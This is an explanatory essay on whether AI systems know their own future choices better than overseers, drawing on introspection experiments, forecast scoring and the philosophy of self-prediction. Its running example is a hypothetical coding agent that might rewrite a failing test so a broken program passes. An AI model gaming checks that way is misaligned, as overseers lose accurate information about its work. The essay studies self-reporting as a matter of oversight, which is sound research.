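# Whether AI Systems Have Privileged Access to Their Own Future Choices

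## What it would mean for an AI to know its own future choices best

In the philosophy of mind, privileged access is the special way in which people know their own current mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on self-knowledge in language models, gives the example of a person who can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour or consulting outside evidence. Other people have to infer the hunger from such evidence.

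Researchers now ask whether AI systems have privileged self-knowledge, including knowledge of choices they have not yet made. An AI deciding between two actions is running the computation that will determine its choice, while its overseers (the people, organisations or monitoring systems responsible for checking its conduct) usually see only part of that computation. The AI might therefore seem able to predict its choice more accurately than they can. If it can, overseers could learn a great deal by asking it. Otherwise, its assurance that it will behave well may be less informative than a record of how often it has behaved well before.

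An AI has privileged access to itself if it can learn about itself in a way that no one else can with similar effort. The condition about effort matters more for AI than for people because the insides of an AI are numbers on a computer, which someone with enough access can copy, read and run again.

### How a language model arrives at a choice

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to everything else. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-word answer takes at least a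 thousand runs.

Two sets of numbers produce those probabilities. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. The network computes the activations as it processes a particular text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the network keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads from that list and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, compare the list to a shared communication channel. If a model has information about the present occasion that does not show in the text, it is in the activations.

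Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Finetuning then trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions followed by good responses, and changes the weights again. Experimenters also use finetuning to teach models to predict themselves, but the extra training can alter the behaviour the models are meant to predict. A conversation changes only the context (the text the model is processing) and the activations, not the weights, so whatever the model picked up is lost when the conversation ends.

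Picking a token is called sampling. A program could always take the most probable token, in which case the same model would give the same answer to the same text every time. In practice, most systems draw at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, that token is "all", and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its probability from 0.44 to 0.59. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

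This randomness limits how well anyone can predict a model's choices. The same model in the same situation may choose differently on different runs, because the draw comes from a random-number generator outside the network. The network's activations therefore can't reveal the result beforehand. When a choice depends on one close draw, the best forecast that the AI or anyone else can make is the probability itself.

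Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Each token becomes input for the next, so a chance draw early in the reasoning can change everything after it. By the time the model reaches its decision, much of that chance is already settled, and the results are in the text, which an overseer with access to it can also read.

An agent is a model that can act in the world by calling other programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back. The agent repeats this loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the history as text each time. Anyone who has the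 model and a saved copy of the text can therefore return the model to the same point and run it again, which nobody can do with a person.

### Three things an AI might predict

Suppose a coding agent is working on a program that fails a test. It can fix the program, or it can rewrite the test so that the broken program passes, which its overseers would consider cheating. Someone who asks the agent to predict its own behavior could want any of three forecasts.

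The narrowest kind of future choice is a model's answer to one known prompt. The questioner shows the model the exact text of a task and asks about the response it would give. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) built an influential test of this kind in *Looking Inward*. They asked models for a property of a hypothetical answer, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option, then ran the same prompt in a separate context and compared the prediction with the actual answer. They asked for a property because a model could "predict" its whole answer by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt. In the basic version of the test, they also set the temperature to zero so that each prompt had only one answer to predict.

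A disposition is how often a system behaves in a given way across a class of situations. For the coding agent, it might be the share of several hundred projects in which it rewrites a test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) study forecasts of dispositions in *Strangers to Themselves*. In one evaluation, they measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each academic subject, and then ask the model to predict those rates. The model has no single internal event to consult, because each rate is a statistic about many separate runs.

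The choice may also be one that the AI is deliberating about now. For example, the agent has read the program, run the tests and written two pages of reasoning, but has not yet touched a file. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the nearest published set-up, in which a model receives "prospective queries" after the user's message and before the assistant's reply. The queries go to a separate "observer" role that shares the assistant's weights, and the assistant never sees the exchange, so the forecast cannot influence the reply. But when an agent writes a forecast in the middle of its own reasoning, the forecast becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next tokens, so it may change the choice.

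Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at another. A model might work out its answer to a given prompt but not its average over a thousand prompts, while a developer with good logs might know that average to within a percentage point and be unable to predict the next run. The intuition about privileged access is strongest for the choice under deliberation, but the tests by Binder and colleagues and by Blandfort and Pawar concern single prompts and dispositions, so their results bear on that intuition only indirectly.

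### Credence, calibration and squared error

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An option credence is a credence about one of the options an agent is still choosing between. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time.

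The Brier score, or squared error, is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose overseers replay the coding agent many times from the same point, and it repairs the program (option A) in 80% of the replays. The agent's credence in A is 0.95 and the overseer's is 0.75.

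| What the agent does | Share of replays | Squared error of the agent's 0.95 | Squared error of the overseer's 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs the program | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| B: rewrites the test | 20% | 0.9025 | 0.5625 |
| Average | | 0.1825 | 0.1625 |

The overseer forecasts better, despite being less confident. The agent's forecast scores better on four replays out of five, so someone who saw only a few runs would probably conclude that the agent knew itself best. Its average score is worse because 0.95 is so far off when the agent rewrites the test.

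The averages follow from a formula. If the event happens with frequency *p* and the forecaster always states *q*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is 0.16 for both forecasters. The second, the penalty for stating the wrong frequency, is 0.0225 for the agent and 0.0025 for the overseer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a score of this family in training. The observer states a probability and earns more reward the closer that probability is to the frequency estimated from samples of the assistant's behaviour, so overclaiming lowers its reward.

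The agent could still win, but only by giving different numbers on different runs. Suppose that in three quarters of the replays its deliberation reaches a state from which it repairs the program 96% of the time, and in the rest a state from which it does so 32% of the time, so the overall rate is still 80%. If the agent could tell which state it was in and reported 0.96 or 0.32 accordingly, its average squared error would be about 0.083. A forecaster who gives the same number every time can't do better than 0.16. An advantage from deliberation would appear as this lower error. Good calibration alone would not establish it, because an outsider who always answers 0.80 is also perfectly calibrated.

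### The first-person argument

Parts of the argument for the AI's advantage appear across the literature. Together they form four premises, the last of which contains the practical advice. The wording and numbering are a reconstruction, not any one author's.

1. An AI's deliberation carries information about its coming choice that outsiders lack.
2. The AI can use that information to form a credence about the choice.
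3. That credence is more accurate than the best that outsiders can form.
4. Overseers should therefore give weight to what the AI reports it will do, and may check it less.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closest to stating premise 1. It argues that an observer sharing the assistant's weights and activations has access to whatever the assistant used to produce its response, while an outside monitor has only the visible output. Barez and colleagues formulate a similar "privileged access hypothesis", and judge that such access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Binder and colleagues already express the hope behind premise 4, suggesting that instead of painstakingly analysing a model's internals "we could simply ask the model". Blandfort and Pawar explain why developers would want to do this. Behavioural tests cover a small fraction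 of the situations a deployed model may encounter, and long tasks with many steps are expensive to stage. Their own results, however, give little encouragement for asking the model instead.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is less secure than it looks. A model answers "what will you do?" by generating more text, and its activations may hold information that never reaches that text. Developers mostly reward models for accurate statements about the outside world and seldom for accurate statements about the models themselves. Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to options it is still choosing between.

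Premise 3 compares an AI's predictions of its own choices with outsiders' predictions, so a weak outside predictor makes the premise too easy to satisfy. An AI that outperforms a person who has skimmed the transcript may still do worse than the best forecast outsiders could make. The experiments also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for models trained to predict themselves over other models trained on the same data, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations help predict it better than other models' explanations do. Even if a model did have an advantage, that would not settle whether it introspects in any richer sense, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues.

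Premise 4 requires the AI to be honest as well as accurate, since an AI could forecast its own choices well and report something else. The premise also combines two recommendations of very different strength. An overseer can give weight to a forecast as one more piece of evidence while keeping every existing check, whereas checking less removes a safeguard.

### What each side can draw on

The AI has its context and its current activations. The context holds its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its actions and its written reasoning, all of which an overseer with complete logs can also read. The activations are harder for outsiders to use, though anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute them. The AI's remaining advantage is convenience, because it can condition on its activations directly without first translating them into something a person can read. But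 it has much less access than the overseer to statistics about its behavior, because it has no record of what it did on other runs unless training has left a trace or someone puts a summary in the prompt.

Overseers can get that record, and they can also make a new one by sampling the model repeatedly. van Duijn and colleagues describe a technique that runs a model several times on one problem and takes the majority answer. Counting the answers from those runs, instead of taking the majority, gives an estimate of how often the model will choose each option. A few runs may be enough. In the coding example, an overseer who knew nothing else and stated the frequency seen in *n* replays would have an expected squared error of 0.16 + 0.16/*n*. With eight replays the error is 0.18, slightly better than the agent's 0.1825. Replays need a faithful copy of the agent's surroundings, which is easy to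 provide for a single question but hard for a week of work on live systems.

Using behavioural records from earlier tests and deployment takes fewer resources per forecast, provided that the new situation resembles the old ones. Overseers can also read the chain of thought, where there is one. They can train probes, simple classifiers that read information from the activations, such as whether the agent is about to rewrite the test. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe generally shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

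Other models can also be used to forecast a target model's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar average the measured behaviour of different models, without consulting the target. This average captures what AI assistants have in common but misses what is peculiar to one of them. Blandfort and Pawar also give a separate model the target's history and ask it to act as an outside analyst.

Few overseers have all of this. A developer has the weights and logs and can run thousands of replays. A company that rents the same model through an interface can sample it and keep records, but cannot probe its activations because it never receives them. An AI could therefore have privileged access relative to its customers but very little relative to its developer.

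## What counts as privileged access

Philosophers use "privileged access" for two advantages. People may know their own minds better than others do, and they may know them by a method that nobody else can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) treats these as related but separate claims. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), the philosopher Alex Byrne calls access "privileged" when beliefs about one's own mental states are more likely to be knowledge than beliefs about other people's, and "peculiar" when it relies on a method that works only on oneself. Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* gives the example of an itch, which people feel in themselves but have to infer in others.

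Privileged access, as defined earlier, is a way of learning about a system that others cannot use as easily. This definition concerns how the knowledge is obtained, while premise 3 of the first-person argument concerns how accurate it is. An AI could have either advantage without the other.

### A special route does not guarantee a better forecast

Suppose the coding agent has read its full log and the overseer has read only a summary. The agent may well forecast its next action better, but it loses that advantage once the overseer reads the full log. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought much human self-knowledge was like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he attributed the difference between knowing oneself and knowing others to people always being present to observe their own behaviour.

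A model can also have some access to an internal event that does not show in the text, yet describe it unreliably. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that language models can detect that experimenters have inserted a concept into their activations, but often name the wrong concept.

An inaccurate report can still be useful if an overseer can correct it. In the earlier example, the agent repaired the program 96% of the time from one state of its deliberation and 32% of the time from the other. Suppose the agent can tell the two states apart but is badly overconfident, stating a 0.99 probability of success in the first and 0.90 in the second. Its average squared error is about 0.168, slightly worse than the 0.16 of an overseer who always states 0.80. But an overseer who has learned from past runs how often the agent succeeds after each report can replace 0.99 with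 0.96 and 0.90 with 0.32, which reduces the error to about 0.083.

Infallibility is a much stronger claim than either advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines people as infallible about their mental states if they cannot be mistaken about being in them, and omniscient if being in a state is enough for them to know they are in it. It gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she doesn't. Kate is not infallible, because she is mistaken about her attitude, and not omniscient, because she doesn't know that she trusts her mother. Few philosophers, if any, now think people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states, and an AI would not need to be either to forecast its choices better than anyone else.

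People are especially bad at explaining their choices. In one of the studies by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), people said they preferred a product for its quality, when all the products were identical and its position had apparently determined their choice. Wilson later wrote that such results apply to the unconscious causes of behaviour and that people still have access to the conscious ones. Even so, the studies suggest that someone can have good access to what they are thinking but poor access to what will determine their choice.

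### An accurate report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the least demanding of the four definitions considered here. On their "lightweight" account, a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They do not require privileged access, since some researchers doubt that even people have much of it. They follow the view that people understand themselves with the same kind of reasoning they use to understand others.

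Comșa and Shanahan try the definition on two cases. In the first, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The process it described included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the description most likely imitated what human writers say, so it does not meet the definition.

In the second case, Comșa and Shanahan asked a Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote a strange line about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count this as introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, and the model reached a correct report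 by reasoning about that sentence. They were making a conceptual point and did not measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but they found out in the same way anyone else in the room could have. Zakharova similarly argues in *Missing the Subject* that the text a model uses to judge its own sampling temperature would support the same judgment about a different system, whereas a person who feels an itch cannot be wrong about whose itch it is.

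### The temperature experiment

Song and colleagues then tested whether models can report their temperature at all. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Gemini models from the original paper were no longer available. In the first study, they asked each model to write a sentence and say whether its temperature was high or low. They varied the topic (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from a video game) and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. They ran every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

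The answers depended mainly on the wording of the request. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature. The models seem to have based their reports on how creative the sentence was.

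The second study used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Song and colleagues compared the writing model's judgment of each sentence with judgments from a fresh instance of the same model and from the other three models, each given the sentence and a description of the request. The writing models did no better than the other models, and none did better than chance.

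*In-Context Neurofeedback* overstates this result when it says that an outside model can infer the temperature from the text. The outside models did as well as the models that wrote the text because both failed at this. The study therefore gives no sign that these models have privileged access to their temperature, but it cannot show how an outside model would compare with one that did know its temperature.

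Temperature is also an odd thing to ask a model about, because the setting takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities. The network's only evidence of the setting is the sampled tokens it receives as input. In principle, a model might still have an advantage over other models, because it has computed how likely each of those tokens was and could detect that unlikely ones keep appearing. However, an overseer with access to the weights could do the same calculation.

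### Definitions that compare the AI with an outsider

Binder and colleagues include the comparison in their definition of introspection. A model, M1, accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, M2, does not when given M1's training data and the same question. This definition excludes facts that are in the training data or follow from it, but it does not specify how M1 accesses the remaining facts.

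"Looking Inward" gives three examples. A model that correctly states the second digit of 9 × 4 is not introspecting, because many other models could work that out. A model that correctly says it is GPT-4o probably isn't either, since that fact is likely to be in its finetuning data or its prompt. The statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not be introspective, depending on the model's training. If the model received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from the training data. Otherwise, the statement could be introspective.

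Comparisons of this kind are now common. *Me, Myself, and π*, for instance, finds that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do, and concludes that they have privileged access to their own policies (roughly, how they respond to inputs). But an overseer who wants to know what M1 will do has options besides asking M2. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, in the situations they tested, one could simply run M1.

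Song and colleagues say an AI introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge of the case could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. The AI's process can make mistakes, as long as an outsider limited to that much computation would make more. Computation here means the amount of calculation, so running the same method on less efficient hardware doesn't count as using more. A model would meet this definition if it could read its temperature from its own internal configuration while an outsider needed a probe that takes a lot of computation to find it.

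The definition works only if copying the AI's self-report does not count as an outsider's own method, because an outsider can always ask the AI and copy down its answer with almost no extra effort. Song and colleagues make clear that the outsider's methods do include running the AI on other prompts and studying the results.

MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* offers a definition that is easier to test. It compares a model, M1, with a second model that has equivalent resources for training and answering and can see M1's inputs and outputs. M1 has privileged access if its account of itself matches its behaviour better than the second model's account of M1 does, including when researchers change either the account or the behaviour and check whether the other changes too.

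### Reports that come from representing one's own states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets the strictest standard. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal, which is the paper's version of privileged access. The report must also come from what the paper calls second-order computation, in which some of the model's internal states represent something about others, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

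They add this condition because everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, its answer comes from its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection. They draw a similar distinction between computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

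Accuracy alone cannot show which kind of process produced a report. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become large enough. If tampering makes activations larger, the rule will detect it reliably without representing the activations as the model's own. They admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest that the evidence for it would be stronger if the supposed monitor worked across different kinds of disturbance, if the model used the monitor's output to express doubt or change course, and if the monitor could distinguish tampering from other causes of large activations.

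### Three hard cases

The definitions differ on whether some of the ways an AI might forecast its own choice count as privileged access. The papers discuss some of the cases in the table directly, and the other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Requirement | Simulating its own answer | Reading its own written reasoning | Reciting facts learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report with the right cause | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
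| Beats a stronger model with the same training data | Counts if the other model cannot match it | Does not count if the other model sees the text | Does not count |
| Beats any outsider at equal or lower cost | Does not count if an outsider can run the same prompt as cheaply | Does not count if an outsider can read the text | Does not count if an outsider can look up the facts |
| Represents its own internal states | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

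In self-simulation, a model predicts its answer by internally running the computation that would produce it. When asked whether it would choose the short-term option, it works out which option it would choose and then reports whether that is the short-term one. Binder and colleagues suggest this as the likely mechanism behind their results. Self-simulation resembles Byrne's account of how people know their own beliefs. To find out whether she believes that it will rain, a person considers whether it will rain. If she concludes that it will, she infers that she believes it. She can hardly go wrong, because drawing the inference already involves believing that it will rain. If she inferred in the same way that someone else believes it, she would often be wrong.

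An overseer can run a model to see its answer, whereas nobody can run another person's judgment. For a one-word answer, this takes about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction. Read strictly, Song and colleagues' definition therefore excludes self-simulation whenever the overseer can recreate the prompt, although they cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation uses a special route, since an observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But they don't think it involves anything second-order, because the model only computes an answer and reads off one of the answer's properties.

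In the second case, the coding agent has written in its reasoning that changing the test would be quickest, and then predicts that it will change the test. Comșa and Shanahan accept this kind of self-report as introspection even if the user never sees the reasoning. On the other three definitions, the agent has no special access, because an overseer with the same text has the same evidence. If a provider hides the reasoning from its customers, the agent has an advantage over them, but the provider could remove it by showing them the text.

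A self-description that repeats a fact from training seems the easiest to classify. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A model can also learn facts about itself that nobody put into words. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options, such as apartments or refrigerators, for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features of the options. The training data contained 5,000 example choices in total but never stated the weights.

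The two finetuned models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Models without the finetuning could not guess the weights. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the models may have learned facts about their preferences during finetuning and later recalled them without examining any decision. Anyone who can sample the choices can also estimate the weights statistically, as the experimenters did to check the reports. The models therefore had privileged access only relative to observers who could not collect those samples.

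### Which definition an overseer needs

The main objection to strict definitions is that they exclude self-reports like those in that experiment, which could give a user true and useful information that the user had no easy way to check. Comșa and Shanahan give another example, in which a model estimates its own uncertainty by generating several answers and measuring how similar they are. An outsider could do the same, but a user may still appreciate being given the estimate. They argue that developers should encourage this kind of self-report because it makes models more transparent.

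Song and colleagues reply that a report of this kind is no different in practice from an external evaluator's. They think introspection would matter because it could let people bypass external evaluators, and a model that uses the same evidence as an evaluator doesn't make that possible. Zakharova adds that a very broad definition also covers the ordinary self-regulation of systems that clearly don't introspect. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A self-report can save work without being privileged, but if it rests on evidence that anyone can use, overseers who have examined the evidence have no reason to trust the AI's conclusion over their own.

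The comparison that Song and colleagues propose is the most useful of the four for the first-person argument, because premise 3 is about whether the AI can beat the best outside forecast. Overseers would have to adapt it to their own circumstances, because staff time, delay and lack of access to the model can limit them more than computation does. The definition in *In-Context Neurofeedback* requires comparing a model with an observer who sees only its text. An experiment of that kind is more relevant to customers who rent a model than to its developer, who can also read the activations.

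Overseers can also use the AI's forecast alongside their own. The overconfident coding agent did worse than its overseer, but it gave different numbers for states to which the overseer gave the same number. Overseers need to measure how much the self-report improves the forecast they could make without it.

Second-order computation, in which a model represents its own states, matters to an overseer mainly because it helps predict when the model's reports will stop being reliable. A model that reports tampering whenever its activations are large will raise false alarms if an unusual prompt also makes them large, and will miss tampering that leaves them small. An overseer can test for both failures without first deciding whether the model represents its own states.

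## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to a choice it is still making

Premise 2 of the first-person argument is that an agent can use what it learns from deliberating to form a credence about its choice. Some philosophers deny this because they think people who are still deciding cannot rationally assign probabilities to their options, although onlookers can.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that agents can't assign probabilities to a choice they are still making, and the philosopher Isaac Levi later gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the view but illustrates it with a choice between red and white wine. In the afternoon, a diner may think there is an even chance of having the red that evening. According to Levi and Spohn, the diner loses that credence on starting to deliberate and gains a new one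 only after deciding. On their view, a friend can think the red is 70% likely while the diner is deliberating, but the diner can't assign it any probability.

### The weak and strong versions

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, agents never assign an option a credence of 0 or 1 while choosing. In the strong version, they assign it no credence at all. The weak version is plausible, since someone certain of ordering the red seems to have nothing left to decide. It is compatible with premise 2 because it allows a credence of 0.95. Only the strong version contradicts the premise.

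Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, thinks Rabinowicz's wording of even the weak version is slightly too strong, because an option can have probability 0 without being ruled out. If there were infinitely many equally likely options, for example, each would have probability 0. Levi requires only that every option remain a "serious possibility", meaning that it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes.

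The strong thesis applies only to the present choice. Levi accepts that people can predict their own future choices the way they predict other people's. The thesis also doesn't rule out conditional credences, so the diner can still think, "If they are out of fish, I will probably have the red."

However, it does extend to events that depend on the choice. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence of 0.3 that she will worry, he would need the same credence that he will go to Iraq, so the strong thesis also rules out a credence about her worrying.

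### What a bet on one's own choice reveals

Spohn and Levi start from the idea that people's bets show their credences. Suppose a bet on rain costs 1 and returns 5 if it rains. The price is 0.2 of the return, so someone who wants to maximise their expected winnings should accept the bet if their credence in rain is above 0.2 and decline it if their credence is lower. A person's betting rate is the ratio of price to return at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet.

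Suppose an agent is choosing between option A, worth 10 to them, and option B, worth 8. Someone offers them a bet that costs 1 and returns 5 if they choose B. They can accept or decline the bet whichever option they choose.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the bet | 10 | 8 |
| Accept the bet | 9 | 12 |

The agent does best by accepting the bet and choosing B, which gives 8 + 5 − 1 = 12. Without the bet, it would have done better to choose A. Because the bet gave the agent an incentive to choose B, accepting it does not show that the agent thought B was likely before the offer.

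Spohn argues that the odds make no difference. If the bet cost 0.40 and returned 2, the ratio would still be 0.2, but accepting it and choosing B would give only 9.6, so the agent should decline. If the bet cost 20 and returned 24, the ratio would be 0.83, but accepting it and choosing B would give 12 again. The decision depends on whether the net gain is more than 2, the difference between the values of A and B. Spohn concluded that agents have no betting rates for their own options, and therefore no credences about them.

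Rabinowicz points out a gap in this argument. An agent who pays 20 for the third bet and then chooses A anyway ends up with −10. If they would otherwise have taken A for 10, they should accept the bet only if they are more than about 91% confident of following through with B. Whether to accept the bet therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about what they will do. Spohn could avoid this problem by assuming that agents are certain they will act rationally, but then an agent who had worked out which option was best would be certain of choosing it, which contradicts the weak thesis.

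Rabinowicz then improves the argument. An agent who thought B unlikely before the offer may think it very likely afterwards, because the offer has made B the better option. A bet cannot measure a credence if offering the bet changes that credence. Unlike Spohn, Rabinowicz concludes from this that an agent's credences can differ from its betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. This does not show that he currently has no credence about whether he will fall asleep.

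Rabinowicz also describes a fairer test, in which the agent agrees to trade a bet at a stated price without knowing whether they will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 10 if it wins and the price is 3. If the agent's credence that it will win is 0.3, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. If their credence is 0.5, buying has an expected value of 2 and selling has one of −2, so an agent who guards against the worse case will refuse. Such an agent will agree only when the price is 10 times their credence.

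This test shows that an agent's credence about which option it will choose could in principle affect how it bets. But any hint about which side of the bet it will have to take gives the agent a new motive, and Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely completely uncertain about this. The result also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule the agent would refuse the bet every time.

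### Whether option credences have any use

Spohn's second argument, which does not depend on bets, is that agents do not need option credences to make a decision. To compare options, an agent needs to know how likely each one is to lead to various results and how much they value those results. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a probability of rain, but not a probability that they will carry the umbrella. In the earlier choice, A is worth 10 whether the agent thinks they are 10% or 90% likely to choose it. Spohn therefore saw no reason to suppose that agents have option credences.

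The first of Rabinowicz's three replies is that a credence can be harmless even if it plays no part in a decision. If the diner had good evidence in the afternoon for an even chance of choosing the red, starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence. The second is that option credences can save effort, because an agent can spend less time considering an unattractive option that they are unlikely to choose.

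The third reply concerns choices in which leaning towards an option changes how good it looks. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a person can stay in one town or flee to another. Death, who predicts people's choices well, waits in the town where he expects the person to be. As the person leans towards fleeing, they become more confident that Death is waiting in the other town, so staying looks better. Leaning towards staying makes fleeing look better.

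Spohn answered that the second and third replies turn decision theory into a theory of the process of deliberation, which is a different subject. That may be a good reason to leave option credences out of decision theory, but it does not show that people who deliberate lack them.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, accepts that option credences do not justify a choice but argues that they help explain how it comes about. He thinks an agent reaches a decision partly by forming self-fulfilling beliefs about what they will decide. Joyce therefore thinks that deliberation requires self-prediction, and that Levi's argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief.

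Joyce's 2009 talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* works through a case by the philosopher Andy Egan in which an agent's credences about what it will do affect how good its options look. The agent can shoot a tyrant or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, a hit 10 and a miss −10. In the agent's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of the people with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of those without it, who always hit when they shoot.

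At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than refraining. But 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an agent who became certain of shooting would expect −5 from it. Only 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so an agent who became certain of refraining would expect 7.5 from shooting. Joyce argues that the agent should not act on the first calculation, because it ignores the evidence their own inclination gives about the lesion. They should keep revising their probabilities until the chance of having the lesion reaches 50% and the two options are equally good.

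At that point, the agent's credence in shooting depends on how they revise their other beliefs. It is 0.6 if they hold fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, and 0.4 if they hold fixed how the lesion affects people's choices. Joyce leans towards the second method but has no principled argument against the first. He also says that the final numbers are no longer simply predictions, because they show how strongly the agent is motivated towards each option. The case therefore gives an agent's credences about their own options a use in deliberation, but it doesn't show that those credences are good forecasts.

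### Hájek's case for option credences

Hájek thinks that credences mainly serve to express uncertainty, and people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do. They can also compare how likely their options are. A diner who is still choosing a wine can judge that having the red is more likely than having the red followed by port, and that both are more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers may become more likely to accept one of them when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even before they have decided.

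Hájek also finds a role for option credences in several theories:

- In game theory, the standard account of correlated equilibrium has players choose their actions in response to a signal. It assumes that everyone knows the probabilities of all the players' actions, including their own.
- Trembling-hand equilibrium, another idea from game theory, allows for a small probability that a player will slip and make the wrong move. Players have such probabilities for their own slips too.
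- Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as repeated revision of option credences. The agent raises their credence in any option that is worth more than their current prospects, until one option is almost certain.
- Frank Arntzenius builds on Skyrms's model. In his version, deliberation ends when the credences stop changing, which can happen before any of them is close to 0 or 1.

In Joyce's talk, one rule for Skyrms's process multiplies the agent's credence in each option by that option's value, then divides by the average value of the options, weighted by the agent's credences. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, so the average is 9. The agent's credence in A rises to 0.5 × 10/9, or about 0.56, then to 0.61, and approaches 1 as the process repeats.

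These numbers would be poor forecasts. Under this rule, an agent who values A at 10 and B at 8 always ends up choosing A. When the agent's credence in A is 0.56, its squared error is about 0.20, while an outsider who knows the rule and both values can predict A with certainty and have no error. A credence can therefore play a role in reaching a decision and still predict that decision less accurately than an outsider's credence does.

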